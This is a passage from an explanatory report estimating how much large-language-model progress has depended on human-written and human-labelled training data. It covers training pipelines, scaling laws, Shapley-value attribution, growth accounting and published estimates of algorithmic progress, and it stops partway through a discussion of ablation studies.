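# How much AI progress has depended on human-supplied data

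## What counts as human-supplied data and how models use it

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Developers train a neural network, which is a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters, on text split into tokens (about three quarters of an English word each). They repeatedly adjust the parameters so that the network gives a higher probability to the token that comes next. Today's chatbots, and the agents that write software, are language models with further training. They have improved very fast through more computing power, better methods, and more and better data. People wrote, labelled or demonstrated much of that data. Researchers' estimates of how much of the progress depended on it differ widely, partly because they define human data differently.

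Human-supplied data is training material whose content or judgments come from people. It includes text, code, labels and demonstrations, as well as the tasks and grading rules that experts write.

### From web pages to a working model

Most developers disclose little about their training data. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, is an exception. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of training for its family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and the institute released the data.

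Training begins with pretraining on a huge body of text. The Olmo team started from 252.6 billion documents in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Filtering out spam, adult content, repetitive text, documents of unusual length and languages other than English left under 39 billion. Removing exact copies left 12.8 billion, and removing near-copies left fewer than 10 billion. The final mix came to 5.93 trillion tokens: 76% web pages, 14% academic PDFs, 7% code from GitHub, and small amounts of mathematics pages, research papers and encyclopedia articles. People wrote nearly all of this, though some machine-written pages may have got through, since the crawl ran to the end of 2024.

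A small classifier scored each page for quality, and the team repeated the best pages up to seven times and discarded the worst. They chose the proportions of topics by training many tiny models on different mixes and comparing the results. Extracting, filtering, deduplicating and mixing existing material is called data curation. The Chinese company DeepSeek does it at a larger scale. For the model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it assembled more than 32 trillion tokens and removed auto-generated and templated pages to reduce the risk of model collapse, the decline in quality that can occur when models train on other models' output.

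Mid-training comes next and uses a much smaller, more selective body of material. *ReMiT* (2026) compares the official mid-training mixes of three model families and finds that all three blend general web text with code, mathematics and scientific reasoning. In the Olmo mix of 100 billion tokens, about 57.5 billion come from datasets that the team labels synthetic (machine-written). The label is loose, since 5 billion of those tokens come from Flan, a collection of older language tasks recast as instructions. Although mid-training added less than 2% to the tokens that the 7-billion-parameter model had seen, the model's average score rose from 23.5 to 59.8 on mathematics tests and from 19.8 to 31.9 on coding tests. The data doesn't account for all of this improvement, because developers also shrink the size of the parameter adjustments at this stage, which helps by itself.

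The result is a model that continues text well but does not reliably answer questions. Fine-tuning corrects this by training the model on demonstrations or other high-quality pairs of instruction and response, according to the standard recipe in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). In the early systems, people wrote many of these examples. The Olmo team used about 2.25 million examples for its reasoning model and commissioned almost no answers from people. It collected requests from existing datasets, including some from real users' conversations with chatbots, and used two openly released Chinese models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, to write most of the reasoning and replies.

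Labelling preferences takes less work than writing answers, because annotators only compare two answers and mark the better one, according to the guide *From Tokens To Agents* (2026). Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices, and adjust the language model towards answers that score well. The Olmo team again used no human annotators. It took 200,000 requests, had a strong model (Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters) and a weak one (0.6 billion) answer each, and simply labelled the strong model's answer as preferred. The useful information was in the contrast between the two answers. Further fine-tuning on the strong model's answers alone lowered a development model's average test score from 70.3 to 64.5, while training on the pairs raised it to 72.9.

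In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model practises by trial and error in RL environments, which are tasks with an automatic grader and sometimes tools. The Olmo reasoning model practised on about 105,000 tasks. For mathematics, a program checked whether the model's answer equalled the reference answer and returned 1 or 0. For code, the grader ran the model's code against test cases. For open-ended chat, where no program can check the result, another language model scored the response. People contributed the problems, some reference answers and the checking rules, and the model produced every attempt.

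Not every developer goes through all of these steps. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), teams often skip preference tuning when a program can check the outcome. Even for work that is hard to check, DeepSeek has dropped the separate reward model, which needs extensive human labelling. Instead, it writes rubrics (lists of what a good answer must contain) and has the language model grade attempts against them, using what *DeepSeek-V4* calls "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations". DeepSeek is describing its own method and doesn't say how many annotations it used, but its account, like the Olmo record, indicates that the later stages now need far fewer human answers and comparisons than the original recipe did.

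Models still need the early human text. Reinforcement learning strengthens attempts that a model already makes and cannot strengthen ones that never occur. *What Broke & Why* calls it "a sculptor, not a source". This description fits a single update better than a long training run, in which rare successes become common and make harder ones possible. Even in a long run, though, the first attempts come from pretraining.

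### Four things called data progress

People who credit AI progress to better data may mean any of four things. A developer can obtain more of the usual human material, such as another trillion tokens of web text. It can curate the same material better, as the Olmo team did when it scored and reweighted its crawl. It can pay for new kinds of human material that are rare on the web, such as an expert's step-by-step demonstration or a lawyer's rules for grading a contract. Or it can have models write the material.

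More web text and expert demonstrations require new work from people, while curation and machine-generated text draw on what people have already produced. An estimate that groups all four as "data" therefore can't show how much progress would have continued without new human contributions. Much real training material also falls between these categories.

The Olmo team had the model Qwen3 rewrite mathematical web pages into 5.6 billion tokens of cleaner text, which the team calls CraneMath. In a trial run, training a model on an equal mix of CraneMath and ordinary web pages raised its score on a standard test of competition problems by 18.5 points. The comparison was with the model before this extra training, so some of the gain may come from the extra training itself. CraneMath's content is human-supplied by the definition above, because the mathematics comes from people even though a model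 wrote the wording. But any improvement over the raw pages comes from the model, since the people who wrote those pages added nothing further.

When a person sets a mathematics problem and a model solves it, the two kinds of data are easier to separate, because the problem is human-supplied and the solution is synthetic. But token counts are a poor measure of what people and models each contributed. Ettinger and colleagues had models generate 100 variants of each of the 7,500 problems in that same competition test's training set, with solutions and discussions, for 1.14 billion tokens in all. Models wrote nearly all of those tokens, but the subjects and level of difficulty of the whole set still come from 7,500 problems written for people.

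When an engineer codes a grading program's rule for whether two algebraic expressions count as the same answer, the rule is human-supplied data because it contains a human judgment about correctness, even though it includes no examples. The many thousands of verdicts the program then produces are machine-made. Engineers also write the training algorithm, but it doesn't count as data because it carries no information about which answers are right. When a model writes the test cases, as happened for part of the Olmo coding tasks, the model supplies much of the judgment about correctness too.

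In a chat log, only the user's requests are human-supplied, whether or not the user meant them as training material. The Olmo team kept requests from WildChat, a public collection of such logs, and had a newer model write new replies. Real requests show what people want from a chatbot, which is hard to invent, but some kinds are overrepresented. In one intermediate sample of 57,819 conversations, a role-play character named Natsuki appeared 1,284 times, and the team capped every character at ten appearances.

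### Compute, error and software progress

To compare data with the other inputs, researchers need a measure of computing effort. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training a model, and a short formula estimates it:

C = 6ND

C is the training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens the model trains on. The 6 comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). Running a model forward on one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. A model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens needs 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion, or about 5.9 × 10^23 operations. For models that use only part of their network on each token, N counts only the parameters in use. The larger DeepSeek model activates 49 billion of its 1.6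 trillion parameters and trained on 33 trillion tokens, which gives about 9.7 × 10^24. The formula leaves out the computation used to generate attempts during reinforcement learning, which can be substantial. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, 20 machines generated attempts while 8 trained the model on them.

The 70-billion-parameter example is a real model, Chinchilla, which a team at the AI laboratory DeepMind built to test a scaling law. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of training data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted this one:

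L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, which grows as the model gives a lower probability to the token that actually comes next. E (1.69 in the fit) is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. A/N^a is the extra loss from having a finite model, and B/D^b is the extra loss from training on a finite amount of text. A and B (406.4 and 410.7) scale these two terms, and the exponents a and b (0.34 and 0.28) set how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

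With Chinchilla's numbers, the model penalty is about 0.08 and the data penalty about 0.16, for a total loss of 1.94. Doubling the text would lower the loss by about 0.029, and doubling the model would lower it by about 0.018, for the same extra compute. If the text stayed at 1.4 trillion tokens and the model grew without limit, the loss would never fall below about 1.85. This limit is the simplest reason to worry about running short of data. It applies only where the formula holds, and Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula to training runs that used each piece of text about once.

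For a given compute budget, the analysis recommends increasing model size and training text in proportion, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the original model sizes were ambiguous by as much as 15.2%. They refitted the scaling law under three interpretations of those sizes and got nearly the same constants and the same ratio. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio minimises loss for a fixed training budget but ignores the cost of running the model afterwards, so developers who want a small, cheap model train it for far longer. The smaller Olmo model, for example, was trained on more than 800 tokens per parameter.

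D counts tokens regardless of who wrote them or how good they are. Better data reduces the training compute needed to reach a given capability. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, calls such reductions software progress, whether they come from better data or better algorithms. The compute-efficiency gain is the factor by which the required compute falls. Suppose that a new filter makes each token of Chinchilla's training text as useful as two were before. The same model then reaches the same loss on 0.7 trillion tokens, and the compute falls from 5.9 × 10^23 to 2.9 × 10^23 operations, a compute-efficiency gain of 2. A developer who still uses the original amount of compute gets a model as good as one that would earlier have needed twice as much. Researchers therefore also speak of "effective compute", which is the actual compute multiplied by the gain.

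In this example nobody wrote a new sentence. A better training algorithm or a purchase of well-edited textbooks could have produced the same factor of 2, so the factor alone doesn't reveal where the gain came from. The field has usually called such gains "algorithmic progress", which Epoch AI considers a misnomer because much of the gain may come from data. An improvement may also help large training runs more than small ones, which a single factor can't show. In one comparison that Epoch AI describes, replacing an older network design with the Transformer, the design behind current language models, gave a gain of a factor of 6.3 at 10^15 operations and 26 at 3 × 10^16.

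### Quantity, quality and coverage

In *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (Forethought, September 2026), Tom Davidson divides data shortages into quantity, quality and coverage, a breakdown he credits to Herbie Bradley. A shortage of quantity means a developer needs more of what it already has samples of, such as Wikipedia articles or coding environments at the same level of difficulty. A shortage of quality means the data teaches the right skill but demonstrates it poorly. Step-by-step expert solutions to hard mathematics problems would help, as would a filter that removes bad examples. A shortage of coverage means the dataset lacks certain knowledge or skills entirely, such as how to operate the machines in a factory.

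It can be hard to distinguish quality from coverage. Davidson also counts a recording of an expert building a financial model in Excel as coverage. The earlier data held plenty of finished spreadsheets but didn't show how they were made.

The scaling law includes the quantity of data directly, as D. Quality affects the fitted constants, so a better filter can improve compute efficiency. The law has no term for coverage. Hoffmann and colleagues define the loss as an average over one fixed distribution of text, and if that distribution contains nothing about running a factory, a model can reach a very low loss without learning anything about it. Estimates of progress based on loss will therefore tend to miss what people contribute when they add a skill that the data lacked.

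## What a "share" of progress can mean

The share of AI progress that came from human data depends on which imaginary history we compare with the real one. Without any human text there would be no language models, so on that comparison the share is 100%. If developers had kept using only the text they had in, say, 2020 but gone on buying chips, some of the later progress would still have happened, so the share is smaller. People often quote such figures without saying which comparison they are making.

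### Four measures

The simplest way to measure an input's share is to remove it entirely and see how much of the result disappears. Courts use a similar "but-for" test for blame. Shares measured this way can add up to far more than 100%. *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which lung cancer occurred in 0.12% of people who neither smoked nor had contact with asbestos, 0.95% of those who only smoked, 0.67% of those exposed only to asbestos and 4.51% of those with both exposures. If the groups were otherwise alike and neither exposure ever protects anyone, the people with both would have had a 0.67% risk without smoking, so smoking was necessary for about 85% of their cancers. By the same reasoning, asbestos was necessary for about 79%. These shares add up to 164% because most of the cancers needed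 both exposures.

A milder comparison is to freeze an input at its level on some date, let everything else continue, and work out how much of the later gain would be missing. The answer depends on the date and on how developers would have used the money and chips no longer going to that input.

The marginal effect is the change in the result when one input rises slightly today and the others stay fixed. Economists usually express it as an elasticity, the percentage change in output for a one percent rise in the input. A developer choosing between more text and a larger model needs this number, but it is a poor guide to what caused past progress.

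The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, divides the whole result among its causes so that the shares add up. The analyst adds the causes one at a time, records how much each one contributes when it arrives, and averages over every possible order:

share of cause i = (1/n!) × sum over all n! orders of [v(P + i) − v(P)]

Here n is the number of causes, P is the group of causes already present when cause i arrives, and v is the result a given group produces. In the cancer example, smoking adds 0.83 percentage points of risk when it comes first and 3.84 when it comes after asbestos. Its average contribution is 2.34 points, or 52% of the 4.51% total. Asbestos gets 46%, and the remaining 3% is background risk. Luo and colleagues reach the same split with a different method, in which two active causes share the responsibility equally.

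*A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition* (Audoly, McGee and colleagues, 2025) explains that economists like the method because it is the only one whose shares sum to the total, don't depend on the order in which causes are considered, are zero for irrelevant causes and scale in proportion with the outcome. When two inputs have an effect only in combination, the method assigns half of it to each, which is a reasonable rule of fairness but doesn't show how the inputs produce the effect together.

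### One training run, several answers

The scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b, is simple enough to apply all four measures to. Suppose a developer moves from a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens to one with 10 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens. Training compute rises 100-fold, from 1.2 × 10^20 to 1.2 × 10^22 operations. Both models are close to the sizes that Hoffmann and colleagues recommend for those compute budgets.

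With the published constants, the penalty for a finite model falls from 0.354 to 0.162, and the penalty for finite text falls from 0.536 to 0.281. The loss drops by 0.447, from 2.580 to 2.133. Data accounts for 0.255 of that drop, or 57%. Because the formula adds the two penalties, data's share is the same whether the developer enlarges the model or the text first, so 57% is also data's Shapley value. *Apportioning causal responsibility* (Sober, 2010) gives a similar example from physics, where it makes sense to ask whether a particle's acceleration owes more to gravity or to electricity because a separate law gives the size of each force.

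If the text stays at 20 billion tokens and all the extra compute goes into parameters, the model grows to 100 billion parameters and its loss is 2.300. About 63% of the gain remains, so 37% depended on the growth in data. If the developer instead keeps the model at 1 billion parameters and trains it on 2 trillion tokens, 87% of the gain remains, so 13% depended on the growth in parameters. The two shares sum to only 50% because each input can partly replace the other. If the text stays fixed over a further 100-fold rise in compute, the share of the total gain that depends on data growth rises from 37% to 49%.

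At the margin, 10% more text would lower the larger model's loss by 0.0074, and 10% more parameters would lower it by 0.0052, so data's share of the combined effect is 59%. Both changes require the same extra compute, so the two effects would be equal if the developer had divided the compute budget perfectly between text and parameters. A marginal share near 50% is therefore a sign that the developer divided the budget well, regardless of how important data is.

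Removing all the data eliminates all the progress, so by this measure data's share is 100%. The formula can't give the resulting loss, because its data penalty becomes infinite as D approaches zero. An untrained network would assign roughly equal probability to every token in its vocabulary, which for 32,000 tokens means a loss of about 10.4. But removing all the parameters or all the compute also leaves no trained model, so each of those has a 100% share.

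The constants themselves are in some doubt. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original training runs by reading the positions and colours of dots in a published chart. They found that the fitting program had stopped too early and that rounding had damaged the printed exponents. The published formula implies an ideal of about 70 tokens per parameter, although the Chinchilla model used 20. Their refit (E 1.82, A 482, B 2,085, exponents 0.348 and 0.366) gives about 20. It shifts every measure except removal:

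| How much of the gain is due to data | Published constants | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Removal: no text at all | 100% | 100% |
| Freezing: text stays at 20 billion tokens | 37% | 29% |
| Marginal effect, relative to parameters | 59% | 50% |
| Shapley value, relative to parameters | 57% | 51% |

Using the original constants unrounded lowers the 57% to 54%. A fit to a different collection of web text, in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), gives 50%, but it assumed equal exponents, which pulls the answer towards one half. The refit by Besiroglu and colleagues is the better guide to the original experiments, but it is still imprecise, with a standard error of 1,293 on B.

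The freezing figures are the least reliable. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens has 0.2 tokens per parameter. Besiroglu and colleagues excluded five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter from their fit because the formula described them badly. Some of the larger models in that group had losses up to 70% higher than others with similar compute. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) also finds that the formula's predictions get worse the further they extrapolate beyond the compute of the runs used to fit it. A real developer with frozen text might therefore keep less than 63% of the gain. But the developer could also train on the same text several times or look for better methods, which the calculation doesn't account for.

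### The residual

Economists met this problem long before AI researchers did. To find out why an economy grew, they split its growth into parts, a method called growth accounting. Barro (1998), in *Notes on Growth Accounting*, sets out the standard version:

growth of output = (capital's share of income × growth of capital) + (labour's share × growth of labour) + g

Nobody observes g directly. Economists usually call it technology or productivity, and calculate it as what remains after subtracting the contribution of measured inputs. *Total Factor Productivity* (Hulten, 2001) reports that American business output grew by 3.4% a year from 1948 to 1996, while capital grew by 3.7% and labour by 1.4%. If capital earned about 35% of income, the two inputs account for 2.2 points of output growth, leaving 1.2 for technology.

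The residual also includes measurement errors and any input that the analyst forgot. Hulten repeats the economist Moses Abramovitz's early description of it as a "measure of our ignorance". *Productivity, R&D, and the Data Constraint* (Griliches, 1998) says the pioneers found its size embarrassing but attributed it to technical change. In Barro's example, the residual grows when workers become better educated and the analyst doesn't account for it, because the benefit of their schooling is then counted as technology.

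When researchers subtract the effect of compute and call the rest algorithmic progress, the rest often includes the contribution of human data as well. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) does this using an experiment where people did consulting, data analysis and management tasks with various language models. Each year of model progress cut the time per task by about 8.3%. The paper attributes 4.8 percentage points of that to greater training compute and the remaining 3.5 to algorithmic progress, which it defines broadly enough to include better data and users' growing skill. The compute estimate was also too imprecise to rule out zero, and any error in it carries over to the estimate of algorithmic progress.

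Growth accounting has another problem that better measurement would not fix. Using the conventional method, Hulten estimated that technology accounted for 34% of American growth between 1948 and 1966. But better technology raises output, some of that output is invested, and the conventional method credits the resulting growth to capital. When Hulten credited it to technology instead, technology's share rose to 64%. Similarly, if AI models trained on human text attracted the investment that later paid for more chips, part of the growth in compute is an indirect effect of the text.

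### Why data is hard to isolate

Tokens are part of compute (C = 6ND), so gains attributed to "compute scaling" already include much of the effect of growth in data. The choice of categories can greatly change a Shapley value. Suppose the two causes in the worked example are the compute budget and the supply of text, instead of parameters and text. Extra text alone then adds almost nothing, because the developer can't train on it without shrinking the model. If the compute budget is increased first, the extra text adds 37% of the gain. The average of the two is 19%, compared with 57% when the causes were parameters and text, although the formula and the two models are the same. With the constants of Besiroglu and colleagues, the average is 14%.

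Developers also choose data and methods together. Chinchilla used the same compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, with a quarter of the parameters and about four times the text. It scored 67.6% on an exam covering 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. One could credit the improvement to the additional text or to the discovery that smaller models should train on more of it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) treats the new ratio of text to parameters as an algorithmic innovation, one of two that account for most of the efficiency gains it estimates for 2017 to 2023. But developers can't adopt that ratio without enough text. The best ratio also depends on the quality of the data. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work in which higher-quality data made it better to train larger models on fewer tokens.

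Data's contribution may also depend on model size, since a large model may learn from material that is useless to a small one. The Chinchilla formula assumes otherwise, so going from 20 to 200 billion tokens lowers the predicted loss by 0.255 for a model of any size. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) instead predicts image-recognition accuracy by multiplying a term for compute by a term for data. More images then help most when compute is plentiful, and each cause's share depends on the order in which the analyst adds the causes. The paper uses Shapley values for that reason.

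Even Shapley values give odd results when one cause derives from another, as machine-written text derives from human text. *Rethinking Data Value* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves that if someone adds a copy of an entire dataset to the training material, the copy receives half of the credit, even when it improves nothing. The paper proposes counting only the orders of adding data that match the real production process, so the original comes first and a useless copy gets no credit. This is a sensible correction for copies, but it favours whatever arrives early. In another of the paper's examples, a dataset adds five points to a model, and an identical dataset from a second supplier later adds one. The ordinary method could give each supplier three points, while the proposed method gives five to the first and one to the second. Applied to AI as a whole, it would favour web text over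 the expert demonstrations that come later.

Outsiders rarely know what data a model was trained on. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2026) compiles its record of data deals from announcements, company filings and press reports because most transactions are private. Researchers therefore use proxies such as a model's release date, which can't separate the effect of better data from that of anything else that improved over the same months.

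The choice of test also matters. Erdil and Besiroglu found that the estimated pace of compute-efficiency gains could vary about tenfold depending on how hard the target score is to reach. Methods seem unimportant when the target is easy enough for old models to reach with more compute, and seem to explain nearly everything when it is so hard that old models may never reach it. The worked example has a milder version of this problem. Measured by loss, the model with frozen text keeps 63% of the gain. But a balanced model could match that loss with only 12 times the original compute instead of 100 times, so the frozen model keeps only about 54% of the gain when it is counted in doublings of compute.

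### Data as an input of its own

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists data beside compute and algorithms, but economic models usually have no separate place for it. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas want one, and write the production function (the relation between inputs and output) as

Y = f(K, L, D, A)

where Y is output, K is capital, including chips, L is labour, D is data and A is technology. Their case is that data behaves unlike the other three. Several developers can use the same text at once, which is not true of a worker's time. Data doesn't wear out with use as a machine does, though it can go out of date. And unlike a pure idea, it has to come from somewhere, often at considerable cost.

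They do not specify the function f, and they say that nobody has yet established how easily compute can replace data. When the supply of data stops growing, progress slows a little if the two are close substitutes and stops if they are strict complements. The Chinchilla formula lies between these cases, since a larger model keeps improving on the same text, but its loss cannot fall below a fixed limit. Including D in the equation helps by keeping data out of the residual, but experiments are still needed to measure how easily compute can replace data.

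The best reason to estimate shares despite these obstacles is that anyone who forecasts progress has to assume something about what each input contributes. An imperfect decomposition is better than an unstated guess, provided the forecaster says which counterfactual it describes. Economists' experience with East Asia shows both the use and the danger of such estimates. Several studies in the 1990s found that the region's rapid growth had come mainly from more capital and labour. The economist Paul Krugman concluded that growth would have to slow down, since each further addition of capital brings less. Hulten objects that these studies credited capital with growth from investment that new technology had caused. Allowing for this raises technology's share of growth in Hong Kong, South Korea and Taiwan from about a third to nearly half. For Singapore, Barro reports that a recalculation using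 wages and returns on capital raised estimated productivity growth from around zero to 2.2% a year.

Barro adds that growth accounting is most useful when the causes of input growth are largely independent of the causes of technological change. AI meets that condition poorly, because the same laboratories buy the chips, choose the data and invent the methods. A forecast therefore needs a counterfactual that matches it. To forecast what happens if human data stops growing while compute continues to rise, the relevant measure is freezing. Using the 57% in the worked example as that forecast would overstate the loss, since the same formula gives a loss of 37% of the gain.

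## Estimates from the historical record of models

Researchers use the historical record because they can't rerun the past decade without some of its human data, which would be the ideal way to measure what that data contributed. They compile a table of past models with each one's release date, training compute and test score, then look for newer models that match an older one's score with less compute. They attribute the saving to software, which includes both methods and data.

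The simplest way to get a rate of progress from such a table is to pick a score, find the models that reached it, and measure how quickly the compute they needed fell. Anson Ho, who reviewed these studies for Epoch AI in 2026, calls this the "lines on a graph" approach. Each line uses only a handful of models, so an unlucky pairing can produce absurd results. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and around a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold improvement every month would compound to 5^12, or about 244 million times, per year.

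The other approach fits one formula to all the models at once. The formula predicts a model's score from its compute (or size), its data and its release date, which serves as a proxy for software quality. This uses far more of the table, but the estimate is reliable only if the formula is.

### Image recognition

Erdil and Besiroglu used the second approach on ImageNet, a test of sorting photographs into categories. They built on a collection of 124 models and kept at most three from any one paper. In their formula, the terms for compute and data can both improve from year to year. Progress is "compute-augmenting" if the same amount of compute achieves more in later years, and "data-augmenting" if the same number of images does.

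"Algorithmic Progress in Computer Vision" estimates that better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given accuracy about every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.6 to 25.4 months. It also estimates that they increased the effective size of a given dataset by about 38% a year, but the interval runs from a 47% fall to a 134% rise, so there may have been no improvement.

The Shapley shares depend heavily on which two models one compares. Between AlexNet, the 2012 model that began the current era of image recognition, and ResNet50, algorithms account for 65% of the gain in accuracy and compute for 35%. Data accounts for none because the two models trained on the same number of images. Later models trained on larger datasets. Between ResNeXt-101 and ViT-e, the most accurate model in the comparison, algorithms account for 30% of the gain, compute for 42% and data for 28%.

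"Data" here means the number of training images. The formula doesn't account for who labelled them or how carefully, so a gain from better labels would appear as algorithmic progress.

### Language models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, extended the method to text. They gathered over 400 models, of which about 231 came with all the necessary information, and compared how well the models predicted Wikipedia articles and the Penn Treebank, an older collection of mostly news text. The models date from 2012 to 2023. The formula starts from the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues and lets both penalties shrink over time:

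L = (A/N^a) × e^(−p(Y − Y0)) + (B/D^b) × e^(−q(Y − Y0))

Y is the year of publication and Y0 a reference year. Software improvements shrink the penalty for a finite model at rate p and the penalty for finite text at rate q. The limit E is missing because the data was too noisy to estimate it.

On this fit, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3). The team tried around 90 versions of the formula, and the ten that predicted best gave a median of 7.8 months. Extended over 2014 to 2023, the trend implies that software made training about 22,000 times more efficient, while the compute used grew about a millionfold. Compute accounted for 58% of the combined growth, counted in doublings. The team warns that no two models in its dataset show a gain close to 22,000-fold.

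The paper's best-known result is a Shapley analysis that attributes 60 to 95% of the improvement to "compute scaling" and 5 to 40% to algorithms. It is easy to read this as leaving nothing for data. But compute scaling in this study means larger models and more text together, and the detailed results separate the two:

| Models compared | Larger model | More text | Parameter efficiency | Data efficiency |
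|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (2012) to LSTM (2016) | 12.7% | 46.5% | 4.9% | 35.9% |
| Recurrent network (2012) to GPT-3 | 48.6% | 32.4% | 2.1% | 16.8% |
| LSTM (2016) to Transformer (2018) | 79.3% | 0.0% | 2.7% | 18.1% |
| Transformer (2018) to GPT-3 | 56.8% | 35.9% | 0.8% | 6.4% |

An LSTM is a network design that reads text one token at a time and was standard before the Transformer. Between the 2012 network and GPT-3, growth in the amount of text accounts for about a third of the improvement, and almost all of that text came from people. The last column is harder to interpret because a model may need less text if it learns better or if the text is better, and Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues say their formula cannot distinguish the two. Data's share for this pair could therefore be anywhere from 32% to 49%. That range also assumes that the two causes are parameters and text, rather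 than the compute budget and the supply of text.

### Whether progress stretched data or compute

The two studies seem to disagree about what improved. In image recognition, compute-augmenting progress explains between four and eleven times as much of the gain as data-augmenting progress. In language, between the 2012 network and GPT-3, the gains from data efficiency are about eight times those from parameter efficiency. If the language result were reliable, it would mean developers had been learning to manage with less human text, or with better text.

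Part of the disagreement comes from definitions. The formula for images has a term for compute, while the formula for language has terms for parameters and text. But halving the text a model needs also halves its training compute, so what the language study calls data efficiency also saves compute.

The language result is also fragile. Ho's review for Epoch AI reports that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed it, so that most of the gains came from parameter efficiency. The scaling law explains why. For a model with 10 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens, doubling either data efficiency or parameter efficiency lowers the loss by 0.034, according to the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues recovered from the Chinchilla experiments. Equal reductions are expected when the compute budget is well divided, and they make it impossible to tell from the loss alone which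 improvement took place. Only models with an unusual ratio of text to parameters could distinguish the two, and a table of a few hundred models, many with missing details, has too few of them.

The fit determines the total much better than its parts, because a higher p with a lower q produces nearly the same losses. So the estimate of overall compute efficiency stayed fairly stable when the split reversed. In the image study, very different sets of constants also fitted the data about equally well, and the fit jumped from one set to another in 2 to 5% of the reruns on resampled data. Neither study is good evidence about whether AI needs less human data per unit of capability than it used to.

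### Newer estimates

Both formulas assume that all developers have equally good software at any given date. This is false, and Parker Whitfill, who also estimates algorithmic progress, argued in 2025 that it can bias the results in either direction. If the developers with the most chips also have the best-curated text, the fit attributes some of the text's effect to the chips. Because chips multiplied over the period, it then attributes too little of the progress to software. If developers with few chips get into the table only when their methods are unusually good, small models look better than they should, and the fit attributes too little to compute and too much to software. Ho, who co-wrote the 2024 language study, calls the criticism potentially "devastating", and according to Epoch AI, the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than that study estimated.

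Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, deal with part of the problem. They also avoid relying on one test for a whole decade, which matters because top models now approach full marks on most new benchmarks within a year or two. Using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, they fitted a single capability number for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, so that a model scores 50% when the two are equal. Models that never took the same test become comparable through others that overlap with both. The team then related capability to training compute:

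capability = k × ln(compute) + b

Here k is the benefit of more compute and b is the quality of the software. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes within a family, such as Meta's Llama 2. Models in a family share the same algorithms and data, so differences between laboratories can't distort k. Across three Llama families, k averaged 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of about 6 each year (e^(0.297/0.168)).

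The result is very sensitive to k, which is in the denominator of an exponent. The first two Llama families give gains of 5-fold and 4-fold a year, while Llama 3.1, with a k of 0.12, gives 20-fold. The team found no reason to exclude Llama 3.1, and reports an overall range of 1 to 50. The method may also credit software with some of the effect of the industry's growing datasets. If the models in a family all trained on the same amount of text, k measures only the benefit of adding parameters, which is smaller than the benefit of adding parameters and text together. Whether or not this bias exists, better data raises b in the same way a better algorithm does.

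In the 2026 review, Ho's best guess is that software progress is about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. This is higher than most published central estimates, partly because it includes post-training (the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pretraining), which has little public compute data. Ho treats the estimate as a judgment that could easily change. The evidence for a figure well above 1 is stronger than any single study, because several methods with different weaknesses all give such a figure. Direct comparisons between models also support it. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does far better on MMLU, a broad exam, which implies a gain of 2- to 5-fold a year.

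A tenfold yearly gain would have made software about a million times more efficient in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which is hard to reconcile with their fairly similar designs. Ho considers two explanations. Most of the gain may have come from better data, as the researcher Beren Millidge has argued, or a few changes in method may become more valuable as training runs grow.

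### Gains that grow with scale

The main evidence for the second explanation comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT. They tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain one innovation at a time, which they could do only with very small models.

They began with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one component and measure how much more compute the model then needs to reach the same loss. They tested choices such as the optimiser (the rule for adjusting parameters) and the way the network represents word order. Most of these changes saved less than half the compute. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying them together predicts a model 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, but a model with all of the changes was only 7.9 times as efficient. Including gains from other papers for better tokenisers (the programs that split text into tokens),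 networks that use only some of their parameters on each token, and better datasets brought the total gain to a factor of about 76, leaving a factor of 290 unexplained.

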